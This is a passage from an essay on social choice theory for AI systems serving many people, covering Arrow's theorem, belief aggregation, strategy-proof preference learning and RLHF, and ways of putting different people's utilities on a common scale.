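- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does the group.
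- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of two options depends only on how each person ranks those two.
- Non-dictatorship: the group has no dictator.

Arrow proved that no rule for three or more options meets all five conditions, so any rule that meets the first four has a dictator. Unrestricted domain suits an AI whose designers must choose a rule before the system has learned what people want, even though the condition may look excessive because people have only one set of preferences at a time.

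For three people, the proof runs as follows.

1. Suppose Ana ranks the options A, B, C, while Ben and Chloe both rank them B, C, A. Everyone prefers B to C, so the group does too.
2. If the group ranks A at least as high as B, it must also rank A above C. Only Ana prefers A to C, so she has prevailed alone against the other two. Otherwise the group ranks B above A, and Ben and Chloe have prevailed together against Ana.
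3. In that case, change the rankings to A, C, B for Ana, C, B, A for Ben, and B, A, C for Chloe. Ben and Chloe still prefer B to A and Ana still disagrees, so by independence the group still ranks B above A. If it ranks C at least as high as B, it ranks C above A, which only Ben wants. If it ranks B above C, it does what only Chloe wants. So somebody always prevails alone on some pair.
4. Say it is Ana, with A against C. Now let her rank the options A, C, B, and let the others put C first and disagree as they like about A and B. The group ranks A above C because Ana prevails there, and C above B because everyone does, so it ranks A above B. By independence, C's position can't matter, so Ana gets A over B whatever the others think of those two. Repeating the argument gives her every other pair.

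Averaging avoids the conclusion of Arrow's theorem because it uses more than people's rankings, the only information the theorem allows. In the example with the compromise M, Ana ranks A first, M second, and B and C last, whether M is worth 0.7 or 0.3 to her. A rule that uses only rankings has to treat the two cases alike, even though all three people prefer M to an even draw when M is worth 0.7 and prefer the draw when it is worth 0.3.

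Arrow left out strengths of preference because he saw no sense in adding one person's utility to another's. Sen later found that including them does not avoid a dictator unless we can also compare them between people. Suppose the rule must give the same result when we change the zero and unit of anyone's utilities. By independence, it can compare A with M using only the numbers for A and M. But a new zero and unit can turn Ana's 1 and 0.7 into 1 and 0, or into any other pair in the same order. The rule can therefore use only each person's ranking, so Arrow's theorem again leaves only a dictator.

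A supporter of averaging therefore gives up Arrow's restriction to rankings and has to compare people's utilities. If we have a common scale that does not depend on which options are available, averaging meets the counterparts of all five conditions. Grades such as "good" and "poor" must also be comparable between people. With an odd number of people, ranking options by their median grade satisfies suitably revised versions of Arrow's conditions. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if people may differ in what they call "good", a similar impossibility result returns.

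Some ways of avoiding a dictator use rankings alone. If the options are hospital sites along a single road, and each person likes a site less the farther it is from their home, majority voting among an odd number of people never produces a cycle, and the middle resident's favorite site beats every other. Where preferences have no such structure, designers have to weaken independence, as *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) advises. This leaves many rules to choose from, and the choice can change the result. In the paper's example with 23 voters and three options, three well-known voting methods each pick a different winner from the same ballots.

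Supporters of selection also have to give up one of the five conditions, non-dictatorship, which may leave only one person with any influence. Arrow's theorem shows that the conditions conflict, but not which one to drop. Independence of irrelevant alternatives has had the weakest defence, and dropping it instead leaves everyone with some influence.

The term "dictator" can make this result sound worse than it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy imagines a committee of three that votes by majority. One member, Zelig, has no opinions of his own and always adopts those of whoever sits nearest, so he is always on the winning side. That makes him a dictator in Arrow's sense, though he controls nothing. Similarly, if an AI that averages preferences agrees with Ana about everything, that alone doesn't show that it serves her. It would serve her if it kept agreeing with her however the others'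 preferences changed.

### Disagreement about the facts

Arrow's people differ only in what they want. Ana and Ben may also differ about what will happen, and the aggregation theorem assumes that they don't. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, asked what happens without that assumption. They required four things:

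- The group's beliefs depend only on its members' beliefs.
- The group's values depend only on its members' values.
- If all members give an event the same probability, so does the group.
- The procedure always leads to a Pareto-optimal decision.

They proved that the group must then take its beliefs from a single person.

Suppose Ana gives rain tomorrow a probability of 3/4 and Ben gives it 1/4. Suppose also that, as a group, they maximize expected utility, and that the group is indifferent between two options whenever Ana and Ben both are.

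1. Ana and Ben agree about the chances of some things, such as coin tosses. Harsanyi's theorem applies to those, so the group's utility is a weighted sum, with weights *w*_A and *w*_B. Let *q* be the probability that the group gives to rain.
2. Consider a bet that raises Ana's utility by 1 if it rains, lowers it by 3 if it stays dry, and leaves Ben's alone. Ana expects ¾ × 1 − ¼ × 3 = 0, so both people are indifferent to the bet, and the group must be too. The group's expected gain is *w*_A(4*q* − 3), which is 0 only if Ana's weight is 0 or *q* is 3/4.
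3. Another bet raises Ben's utility by 3 if it rains, lowers it by 1 if it stays dry, and leaves Ana's alone. Ben expects ¼ × 3 − ¾ × 1 = 0. The group's expected gain is *w*_B(4*q* − 1), which is 0 only if Ben's weight is 0 or *q* is 1/4.
4. Since *q* can't be both 3/4 and 1/4, one of the weights is 0. If it is Ben's, and the group has any preferences at all, it has Ana's beliefs as well as her utilities.

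The argument requires both kinds of disagreement. If Ana and Ben agreed about rain, *q* could match both of them. If they had the same tastes, no bet could affect one without affecting the other.

Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, proved general versions of this. Weak forms of the Pareto condition lead to dictatorship, and no rule satisfies the strong form. In the example, strong Pareto would require both weights to be positive, which the bets rule out. His proofs need technical assumptions, chiefly that no person's beliefs or tastes are a combination of the others'. Where these fail, other rules may exist. A large population could easily contain people whose views are a combination of other people's, but that would be a fragile basis for a design.

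The best-known reply rejects the Pareto condition. *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) describes two gentlemen who have agreed to a duel. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0, and losing, which is fatal, at −5. Each also believes he has at least an 85 per cent chance of winning. Even at 85 per cent, the duel is worth 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.1 to each, so both prefer it to no duel.

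Their average utility is −2 whoever wins, so an AI that averages would prefer no duel whatever it believed about their skill. Even with unequal weights, no belief could make it favour the duel unless one man's weight was above 5/6. The Pareto condition still requires it to favour the duel, because both men do. Gilboa and his co-authors call this agreement *spurious unanimity*, a term they take from Mongin. The men want opposite results, and they agree to fight only because at least one of them is badly wrong about the odds.

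They propose instead that the group must follow a unanimous preference only when everyone agrees on the chance of each result. They prove that this restricted condition holds exactly when the group's utility function is a linear combination of its members' functions and its probabilities are a linear combination of theirs. So a condition that applies only to agreed chances also constrains what the group should believe where people disagree. The proof starts with an event to which everyone gives a probability of 1/2. Everyone is then indifferent between getting *x* if it happens and *y* if it doesn't, and the reverse. The group has to be indifferent too, so it must also give the event a probability of 1/2.

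The theorem by itself permits a dictator, as Harsanyi's does. Gilboa and colleagues argue that the men's agreement is no reason for society to approve of the duel, but they don't claim that the duel ought to be stopped.

The original Pareto condition seems a small thing to give up, and supporters of selection will probably want to give it up too. The dictator in these theorems supplies beliefs as well as preferences. Suppose an AI serves only the first gentleman but knows that the men are equally matched. It expects the duel to be worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 5 = −2 to him, so it stops a fight that both men want. This violates the condition, just as averaging does, because an AI could satisfy it only by copying its chosen person's mistakes.

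A well-informed AI may have trouble even with the restricted condition. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) objects that people can agree on a probability that none of them would keep if they pooled what they know. For example, a prize is in one of four boxes. Ana has learned that it isn't in box 1, and Ben that it isn't in box 2. Each gives box 3 a probability of 1/3, so the average of their beliefs is also 1/3. Together they know that the prize is in box 3 or box 4, which makes the probability 1/2. If a bet on box 3 would gain each of them 1 or lose each of them 0.6, both would reject it based on what they know separately but accept it if they shared their information.

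Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, still adds up values, but he combines probabilities by multiplying them, taking a root and rescaling the results to add up to 1. In the box example, this rules out any box that either person has ruled out and gives box 3 a probability of 1/2. He argues that a group's preferences should change with new evidence as a rational individual's do, and shows that only rules of this kind achieve this while remaining continuous and minimally Paretian. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) studies people who hold a range of probabilities instead of a single one. The group still adds up tastes, and its beliefs are again weighted averages of its members'. All these replies add up what people want, but they differ in how they combine beliefs.

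### Weights that shift towards the better predictor

One can also keep the full Pareto condition and give up fixed weights. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) imagine that Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values no cake at 0, half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90 per cent sure it will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will be green.

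If the robot halves the cake, Alice and Bob each get 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer the second policy, which is a bet on the colour. No robot that maximizes a weighted sum with fixed weights can give them both 27. If Alice's weight is above 2/3, she gets the whole cake whatever its colour. If her weight is below 1/3, Bob gets it. In between, the robot cuts the cake in half.

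Their theorem describes every Pareto-optimal policy for people who disagree in this way. The AI judges how good an action is for each person by that person's own beliefs, updated on what the AI has observed, and multiplies each person's starting weight by the probability that person assigned to those observations. Suppose Alice and Bob start with weights of 1/2 each and the cake is red. Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, a ratio of nine to one, so Alice gets the cake. If the two had the same beliefs, their weights would change by the same factor and the policy would reduce to Harsanyi's weighted sum. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) contains an earlier version of the theorem.

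This avoids the impossibility because the group's values now depend on the facts. The robot puts more value on Alice's having cake when the cake is red, although nobody cares about its colour. Mongin had already studied values that depend on the state of the world in *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*. The paradox disappears if this dependence is unlimited, but then we can't work out people's probabilities from their preferences. He found that dictatorship and impossibility return for some of the possible states if the dependence is limited enough to recover the probabilities, though only under stronger technical assumptions.

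The shifting weights are a drawback for anyone who chose averaging to avoid a dictator. An AI makes many observations, and their effects on the weights multiply. If Ana gives each of a hundred observations a probability of 0.6 and Ben gives each 0.5, weights that started equal end up at about 83 million to one in Ana's favor. The AI then serves Ana almost exclusively. Ben agreed to this policy only because he expected to be the better predictor, and being wrong did not reduce his needs. Critch and Russell note that the people must remain willing to uphold the agreement after its bets have been settled.

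Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, would not count the cake bet as an improvement. They accept trades based on different tastes, because tastes can't be mistaken, but not trades based on incompatible beliefs, because at least one person must be wrong. Their condition is that everyone prefers the trade and that some single belief would justify it for everyone. The cake bet and the duel both fail the second part. Alice prefers the bet to half a cake only if red has a probability above 2/3, and Bob only if it has a probability below 1/3, so no single belief justifies the bet for both.

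Shifting weights are best suited to a bargain between parties who would otherwise refuse to join. Designers who can set the terms and want to treat people equally have good reason to keep the weights fixed and let the AI use the best evidence available.

### Honest reports

So far the AI has known what people want. If it has to ask them, they may lie to get a better result, and averaging gives them a reason to. Suppose Ana and Ben have these utilities:

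| Option | Ana | Ben | Honest total | Ben's false report | Total with false report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1 |
| M | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 1 | 1.6 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If both are honest, the AI chooses A, which is worth 0.5 to Ben. If Ben instead reports that A is worthless to him and M is as good as B, the AI chooses M, which is actually worth 0.7 to him. He gains 0.2, Ana loses 0.4, and the true total falls from 1.5 to 1.3. Limiting everyone to a scale from 0 to 1 doesn't prevent this, since Ben's false report uses the same scale as his honest one.

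Ben does need to know something about Ana's preferences. If B had been worth 0.55 to her, his honest report would have given him B, his favourite, with a total of 1.55. The same lie would still have produced M and left him 0.3 worse off.

A rule is *strategy-proof* if nobody can gain by misreporting, whatever other people report. Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s that any strategy-proof rule that involves no chance and can produce three or more results has a dictator. Gibbard extended this to lotteries in 1977. Suppose there are at least three options, people report rankings, and an option that everyone ranks first is certain to be chosen. Then the only strategy-proof rules are random selection of a person with fixed chances, including the case in which one person is certain to be selected. Aanund Hylland showed in 1980 that asking for utilities instead of rankings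 doesn't add any others.

Random selection gives people no reason to lie. Ben's report matters only if he is drawn, and the AI then does whatever his report favours, so he does best by telling the truth. But under any rule that compromises between people's preferences, his report changes the compromise, and he can try to move it towards what he wants by lying.

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) explains that without the requirement about unanimous first choices, Gibbard's work also permits rules that narrow the choice to two results, and lotteries over such rules. For example, an AI could draw two options at random and let people vote between them. Nobody gains by lying when there are only two options. In the original example, where M is worth 0.7 to Ana, Ben and Chloe, half of the possible pairs include M, and M wins whenever it is in the pair. If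 a coin settles ties, each person expects ½ × 0.7 + ⅙ × 1, or about 0.52, compared with 0.33 under random selection. But when everyone has the same favourite, half of the draws leave it out. A designer who insists on honesty therefore still has some choice, but none of these rules can guarantee the best compromise.

Honesty is valuable mainly because it leads to better decisions, but it doesn't lead to a better one in the example with the false report. An even draw between Ana and Ben gives A or B, with an expected total of ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 1 = 1.25, which is less than the 1.3 that averaging produces even after Ben lies. A supporter of averaging can reasonably give up perfect strategy-proofness, as long as exaggeration does only limited damage.

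### What random selection costs in the worst case

Computer scientists have measured how much a group can lose from random selection. They assume that people and options can be represented as points in a space, and that the distance from a person to the chosen option measures how bad that option is for that person. A rule's *metric distortion* is the largest possible ratio of the expected total distance under the rule to the total distance for the best option. Anshelevich and Postl, in *Randomized Social Choice Functions Under Metric Preferences* (2015), proved that random selection with equal chances has a distortion of exactly 3 − 2/*n* for *n* people.

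Three people choosing a hospital site can reach the bound. Ben and Chloe live at site X. Ana lives midway between X and Y, 1 kilometre from each, and very slightly prefers Y. The three travel a total of 1 kilometre if the hospital is at X and 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 kilometres if it is at Y. If one of them is picked at random to decide, the hospital goes to X with probability 2/3 and Y with probability 1/3, so the expected total is 7/3 kilometres. That is about 2.33 times the best total, as the formula gives for *n* = 3. As the number of people living at X grows, the ratio approaches 3.

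Fixed selection has no such limit. If the designers had named Ana, the hospital would be at Y, and the total would be five times the best possible. With 100 people, 99 of them at X, it would be 199 times the best. Drawing lots is therefore far safer than naming someone whose position relative to everyone else is unknown.

Random selection also compares well with other rules that use only rankings. *Breaking the Metric Voting Distortion Barrier* (2023) describes a two-person example in which no rule can guarantee a ratio below 2, or below 3 without using chance. Random selection also typically does better than its worst case. According to *The Metric Distortion of Randomized Social Choice Functions* (2024), if people's rankings are drawn at random, its average distortion approaches 2 as the number of people grows. *Sensitivity and Differential Privacy in Metric Voting with Distortion below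 Three* (2026) notes that changing one person's ranking in a group of *n* shifts the probabilities of the results by at most 1/*n*, so each person has little influence in a large group.

These results depend on treating preferences as distances. Suppose instead that M is worth almost 1 to each of *n* people, and each has a different favourite that is worthless to everyone else. Random selection then gives each person about 1/*n* on average, so the group loses nearly all the value of M when *n* is large. This can't happen with distances. If M is very close to both Ana and Ben, they must be close to each other, and Ana's favourite, which is at least as close to her as M is, can't be far from Ben. The assumption is plausible for hospital sites but much less so for religions or ways of life, where people who find each other's ideals worthless may still find a compromise tolerable.

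### Learning from people who may exaggerate

An AI can also infer what people want from their behaviour, but a person who knows the method can act as if they liked something more than they do. Fickinger and colleagues study an AI that watches several people perform a task, estimates their preferences, and acts to maximize the sum. They call the general situation a *multi-principal assistance game*. For one common way of learning from demonstrations, they give a fast procedure for computing which misleading behaviour benefits the person most. It took very little time in a small simulated grid world, so designers can't rely on manipulation being too hard to compute.

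The proposed solution is to learn from behaviour that matters to the people doing it. Suppose people value the direct results of what they do β times as much as the results of what the AI does later. If rewards are whole numbers no greater than *M* (here a number, not the compromise), then someone who departs from honest behaviour loses at least β and can gain at most *M* by misleading the AI. When β is greater than *M*, everyone does best by behaving honestly, whatever rule the AI uses to combine their preferences.

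A smaller β also helps. In the paper's example of a three-person vote among three options, where each person picks a favourite and ties are settled at random, the share of possible preferences open to manipulation falls from 1/3 when β is 0 to 1/9 when β is 1. The method works best when people get most of what they want through their own actions. An AI powerful enough to shape everyone's future creates the opposite situation, because a little pretence now could gain someone a great deal later.

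Developers commonly train language models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People called *labelers* compare pairs of a system's outputs, a program fits a numerical reward to their choices, and the developers train the system to earn a high reward. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ask what happens when labelers try to steer the result. In their model, each labeler's reward is a weighted sum of known features of an output, and the aim is to maximize the average reward across labelers.

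Two existing methods for combining different people's feedback are not strategy-proof. With one of them, a single dishonest labeler can make the result almost arbitrarily bad. In one example, a labeler who disagrees strongly with everyone else pretends to care a great deal about a feature that matters to nobody, and so gains a large influence over what the system does.

Full protection can also mean a much lower average. Using the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that any strategy-proof method can do as badly as 1/*k* of the best achievable average, where *k* is the number of labelers. Random selection reaches this same proportion in the example where M is worth almost 1 to everyone. This is a worst-case result, and more data doesn't improve it.

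The paper therefore proposes a method meant to ensure that labelers gain little by lying. It estimates each labeler's reward separately, along with a margin of error. It then takes the median of the labelers' weights for each feature and picks the behaviour that does best under the least favourable estimate within the margins. Exaggeration has little effect on a median. If three people give a feature weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, and the last raises hers to 10, the mean rises from 0.53 to 3.57, but the median stays at 0.5.

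Under further assumptions, including that the system can vary the features independently, the most a labeler can gain by lying shrinks as each labeler makes more comparisons. The result also approaches the best average as the numbers of comparisons and labelers both grow. These proofs are about a simplified model, and in real text, features such as length and detail are often linked.

The median also discards some information about how strongly people feel, which averaging was meant to capture. If Ana and Ben are mildly against something, with weights of −0.1 each, and Chloe is strongly for it, with a weight of 0.9, the mean is 0.23 and the median is −0.1. Using the median prevents Chloe from getting her way by exaggerating, but it also means she is overruled even if her preference really is that strong.

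## Putting different people's utilities on one scale

Even if nobody exaggerated and an AI knew everyone's preferences exactly, it couldn't average them until someone decided how many units of Ben's utility equal one unit of Ana's. In the example with the compromise M, multiplying Ana's numbers by 100, or even by 5, makes her first choice win without changing any of her preferences.

Choosing one person's utility function requires no common unit, even when the AI picks the person by lot, and this is the method's clearest technical advantage. But if Ana cares about Ben and Chloe, she still has to decide how to weigh Ben's gains against Chloe's in her own utility function.

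A *normalization* is a rule for setting the units of each person's utilities. It rescales them so that some measure of how much they vary between options is the same for everyone. The main proposals differ in which measure they use.

### Equal range

The simplest normalization gives each person's worst option 0 and their best option 1. Adding up the results is called *relative utilitarianism*, which *Relative Utilitarianism* (Dhillon and Mertens, 1999) derives from weakened versions of Arrow's conditions. The main change is that independence of irrelevant alternatives no longer requires the group to ignore how strongly people feel. Some dependence on other options is unavoidable if preferences are our only evidence, because we need a third option, such as B, to measure how strongly Ana prefers A to M.

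*Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism* (Karni and Weymark, 2024) derives the equal weights by adding an impartiality condition to Harsanyi's conditions. If only two people care about a choice, and they want opposite things equally strongly, the group must be indifferent. The paper measures the strength of a preference between two outcomes by the equivalent change in a person's chance of their best outcome. M is as good for Ana as a 0.7 chance of A with B otherwise, so moving from M to A is equivalent to raising her chance of A from 0.7 to 1, and her preference has a strength of 0.3.

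By Harsanyi's theorem, the group's utility is a weighted sum of its members' utilities. If a choice raises Ana's utility by 0.2 and lowers Ben's by 0.2, the sum changes by 0.2*w*_A − 0.2*w*_B, which is 0 only if their weights are equal. The same applies to every other pair, so everyone has the same weight.

The proof depends on treating 0.2 of probability on Ana's best outcome as equal to 0.2 of probability on Ben's. Karni and Weymark present this as a moral judgement to treat people as if they all had the same capacity for well-being, even if they don't. They follow the economist Lionel Robbins, who wrote in 1938 that the assumption of equal capacity rests "upon ethical principle rather than scientific demonstration".

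Segal (2000), in *Let's agree that all dictatorships are equally bad*, reaches a similar rule for dividing a society's resources. Each person's weight is 1 divided by the highest utility they could get from those resources. This follows from the idea in the title. Suppose having nothing is worth 0 to everyone. If Ana gets everything, the weighted total is her weight multiplied by her highest possible utility. For this to be just as bad as giving everything to Ben or Chloe, the total must be the same in all three cases, so each person's weight must be inversely proportional to their maximum.

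Hibbard's 0-to-1 ratings resemble equal range, but they limit people's ratings without stretching them to fill the scale. Someone whose ratings all lie between 0.4 and 0.6 has a fifth of the influence of someone who uses the whole scale. That might be right if that person is content with most things, but it fits badly with Hibbard's comparison to "one person, one vote", because a ballot counts in full however little the voter cares. Hibbard also expects averaging over many people to filter out inconsistencies in individual ratings. Random errors do tend to cancel, but if people in one country habitually avoid the ends of a scale, averaging will give them less influence.

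### Equal variance

Equal range depends only on a person's best and worst options. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord, in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, argue that this gives some people more influence than others, and they propose equalizing the variance instead. Variance is the average squared distance of a person's utilities from their mean, and its square root is the standard deviation. Dividing each person's utilities by their standard deviation gives everyone a variance of 1.

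The choice between the two rules can decide what the AI does. Suppose two new people, Dora and Emil, value four options as follows:

| Option | Dora | Emil | Total with equal range | Total with equal variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 2.35 |
| *b* | 0.05 | 1 | 1.05 | 2.12 |
| *c* | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| *d* | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both people already use the full scale from 0 to 1, so equal range doesn't change their numbers and the AI chooses *b*. If we count all four options equally, Dora's standard deviation is about 0.426 and Emil's is 0.5. Dividing each person's utilities by their standard deviation makes *a* worth 2.35 to Dora, while *b* is worth 0.12 to her and 2 to Emil. The AI now chooses *a*. Dora's numbers count for more because most of her options are close together, which makes her standard deviation smaller.

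MacAskill and colleagues illustrate the problem with equal range in a paper that covers conflicts between moral theories in one person's mind as well as conflicts between people, since both need a common scale. Sophie is 99 per cent confident in a form of utilitarianism on which the best possible outcome is ten billion happy lives and the worst is ten billion lives of agony. She gives the other 1 per cent to a theory that absolutely forbids lying. Equal range makes a lie as bad on the second theory as the worst outcome is on the first, so Sophie may not lie to a murderer at her door, even to save her family. Similarly, one person who sorts everything into permitted and forbidden could overrule 99 others if the decision covers only a tiny part of their much more varied scales.

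MacAskill and colleagues want a normalization to give everyone "equal say", and they make this idea precise in two ways. One is to measure a person's influence by how far their utilities are from being all the same, since someone who is indifferent between all options has no influence. For Dora, the nearest set of identical numbers is her mean, 0.2625, repeated four times. The straight-line distance from her utilities to that set, calculated as in Pythagoras's theorem but with four coordinates, is 0.85. Emil's distance is 1. These distances are proportional to the standard deviation, so making them equal also makes the variances equal.

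Measures other than straight-line distance give different results. If we use the largest gap for any single option, the same argument leads to equalizing the range of people's utilities. If we add up the gaps, it leads to equalizing people's average distance from their median. The paper favors straight-line distance because it treats every direction alike, but says this isn't obviously the right choice.

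Their other argument is based on voting power. Suppose we know nothing about what other people want and give someone a little extra weight. The chance that this tips a decision between two options is proportional to the difference between the options on that person's scale. If equal say means an equal chance of tipping decisions, we should equalize the average difference between pairs of options. But a person gains more from tipping a decision they care more about. The chance multiplied by the gain is proportional to the square of the difference, and averaging this over pairs of options gives a multiple of the variance.

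This is the better argument, because a chance to settle something you barely care about isn't worth much. But it assumes complete ignorance about everyone else. Once the AI knows that Emil agrees with most people and Dora with hardly anyone, equal variance will not give them an equal chance of getting what they want.

Some other rules are easier to reject. To show that equal range was arbitrary, Sen suggested giving a person's worst option 0 and making their utilities add up to 1, and the philosopher Andrew Sepielli suggested equalizing the gap between the mean and the best option. In the example, Sen's rule chooses *a* and Sepielli's chooses *b*. MacAskill and colleagues object that these rules treat mirror-image preferences differently. Suppose that, out of ten options, one person loves one and another hates one, and each is indifferent between the other nine. Sen's rule gives the first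 person nine times as much weight as the second, and Sepielli's does the reverse. Equal range and equal variance give both people the same weight.

### Which options count

Adding an option that nobody would choose can change which option has the highest normalized average. Suppose we add *e*, which is worth 0 to Dora and −1 to Emil on their original scales. Equal-range normalization now has to fit Emil's utilities, which run from −1 to 1, into a range of 0 to 1, so his gain from getting *b* instead of *a* shrinks from 1 to 0.5. Option *a* now totals 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 and *b* totals 0.05 + 1 = 1.05. The AI switches from *b* to *a*, although *e* is the worst option for Emil and no better than the worst for Dora. Dora could therefore get the option she prefers by adding one that is very bad for Emil.

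Equal variance has this weakness too, and it is also sensitive to how we divide up the options. Suppose *a* is a concert hall and the designers list it twice, once with red seats and once with blue, though neither Dora nor Emil cares about the colour. Dora's standard deviation rises to 0.482 and Emil's falls to 0.490. The totals become 2.07 for *a* and 2.14 for *b*, so listing Dora's favourite twice makes her lose. Duplicates don't affect equal range.

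Designers could normalize utilities separately for each decision, using only the options available then. MacAskill and colleagues call such methods *narrow* and prove that all of them can produce circular choices. When there are only two options, a narrow method has to give each person the same utility gap between them, however strong their preference is. It therefore follows the majority, which in Condorcet's example prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Narrow methods also treat every decision as equally important to everyone, so a life-or-death choice for Ana counts no more for her than for Ben, who only slightly prefers one option.

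*Broad* methods avoid both problems by setting the scales once, across all the decisions the AI might face. But the designers then need to specify how likely each option is to come up. MacAskill and colleagues propose using the decision-maker's *fundamental prior*, the probabilities it starts with before it has any evidence. If the scales depended on its current probabilities, they would shift as it learned more, and it might choose one option while knowing it would later wish it had chosen another.

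This gives the designers of an AI that serves many people a lot of power, because the starting probabilities they choose determine how much each person's preferences count. If they give more probability to futures that differ greatly in religious matters, devout people's utilities will vary more. Giving everyone's utilities equal variance then scales theirs down, so devout people lose influence over everything else. The designers might do this without intending to favour anybody.

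Broad methods are also hard to apply, because they require knowing roughly where an option falls among all possible options. MacAskill and colleagues reply that they aim to say which choice is correct, and that finding a practical procedure is a separate task. That reply is reasonable in philosophy, but designers need something an AI can at least estimate.

### The utility monster

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick objected to adding up utilities by imagining a *utility monster*, who gains far more from any resource than other people lose by giving it up. A utilitarian would apparently have to let the monster take everything, and an AI that averages utilities would do the same.

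Whether Ana is a utility monster depends on the common scale, and equal range rules monsters out. Switching options can't change anyone's normalized utility by more than 1, so if Ana's best option is the worst for both Ben and Chloe, and they share a favourite, their favourite has a higher average than hers. MacAskill and colleagues note that fairness might be a reason to limit a monster's influence this way, even if its preferences really are stronger.

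But a normalization can still give some people unusual influence. With equal range, people who rate every option either 0 or 1 have the most influence, which gives people a reason to exaggerate. With equal variance, people who care about only one option have the most. Suppose there are 10,000 equally likely options, and Dora values one at 1 and the rest at 0. Her standard deviation is about 0.01, so after normalization, getting her favourite is worth about 100 units to her. Emil values half the options at 1 and the other half at 0, so his standard deviation is 0.5 and he has at most 2 units at stake. It would take about 50 people like Emil to balance Dora if they disliked her favourite. This is partly fair, since Dora has no influence over the choice among the other options. But the number of people she can balance grows with the number of options, which is hard to accept if her one concern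 is how everybody else should live.

A bounded scale also loses information when someone really has more at stake. Suppose the AI has one dose of a painkiller, Ana is in agony, and Ben has a mild headache. If the AI normalizes for this decision alone, each person's best option is worth 1 and their worst is worth 0, so the result is a tie. Broad normalization fixes this case because each person's scale runs from the worst life they could have to the best, and agony takes up much more of Ana's scale than a headache does of Ben's.

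However, broad normalization can't account for permanent differences between people. If all of Ana's pains and pleasures were ten times as intense as Ben's, equal range would make them count the same. The AI would then give Ben the dose whenever his pain took up a slightly larger share of his own scale, even if Ana's was far worse. Karni and Weymark accept this consequence because their rule treats differences in people's capacity for well-being as morally irrelevant. Ignoring these differences is attractive when someone claims a special capacity for enjoying luxuries, but much less so when people differ in how badly they suffer. How often equal range makes this mistake depends on how much people's capacities differ, which we can't find out without comparing them.

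### Whether comparison is impossible or only imprecise

Choices under risk can't settle how one person's utility compares with another's, as sceptics rightly point out, but people regularly use other evidence to make such comparisons. A nurse treats a patient who can't breathe before one with a sprained wrist, without asking what gambles either would take. She relies on how the patients look, what she knows about the human body, and perhaps her own experience of pain.

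The nurse may be comparing needs rather than preferences. She would probably treat the first patient first even if he were calm and the second were desperate to be seen. Everyday judgements like hers are better evidence that we can compare how badly off people are than that we can compare how much they want things. Designers who rely on such judgements therefore have to decide whether the AI should give weight to strong wishes that don't reflect a serious need.

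Sen showed how to use rough comparisons of people's utilities. He pointed out that we can reasonably say the burning of Rome reduced the Romans' total welfare, even if the emperor Nero enjoyed it. To deny this, one would have to think Nero's pleasure might have outweighed the suffering of the whole city. We don't know exactly how to convert his utility into other people's, but we can rule out some conversion rates. Sen called this *partial comparability*. We then rank one option above another only if its total is higher at every rate we haven't ruled out. We can rank more options as we rule out more rates, but if we can't rule out any, we can rank only options on which nobody disagrees.

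In the example with Ana, Ben and Chloe, very rough comparisons are enough. M has a higher total than A, B or C as long as nobody's unit is worth more than about 4.6 times anyone else's. The example with Dora and Emil needs a much more precise comparison, because *b* beats *a* only if Dora's unit is worth less than about 1.05 times Emil's. Equal range and equal variance give different results there because the options are so close on the original numbers. If we know only that Dora's unit is worth between half and twice as much as Emil's, we can't rank *a* against *b*.

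In such cases, an AI could pick one rate from the range and use it for every decision, which would keep its choices consistent. If it changed the rate between decisions, its choices could form a cycle. But a wrong rate can still lead it to choose a much worse option. If Dora's unit is really worth twice as much as Emil's, *a* is worth 2 of his units and *b* only 1.1. Designers could also use rules that need no conversion rate, such as voting. Tan and colleagues argue that even people who accept Harsanyi's weighted sum as an ideal may often do better with other rules in practice.

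Comparing people's utilities therefore seems possible but imprecise, at least for things like pain, hunger and illness, which affect most people in similar ways. It is much harder for animals, whose experiences we understand less well, and for people's ideals. A nurse can't judge from experience whether a devout person's wish for a religious society is stronger than a secular person's wish to live without one. Normalizing their utilities can still give the two an equal say, but that would be a rule for treating them fairly, not a measurement of how much each cares.

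## The arbitrariness objection, against one person and against the average

An AI that follows Ana alone needs no common scale for her utilities and Ben's, but its designers have to explain to Ben why they chose her. According to the arbitrariness objection, they can't. The objection has two premises:

- Giving one person complete control over what happens to others requires a reason that the others could accept.
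- No candidate has such a reason.

If both premises are true, nobody should have that control. It doesn't follow that the AI should average everyone's preferences, since the designers could also limit what the AI controls, or not build it. The first premise is attractive because Ben has to live with the result. It requires only a reason he *could* accept, because if it required his actual agreement, anyone could block any arrangement by refusing. The second premise is more doubtful, and whether it is true depends on how the designers chose Ana.

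### Four ways to choose one person

The word "arbitrary" covers several kinds of choice:

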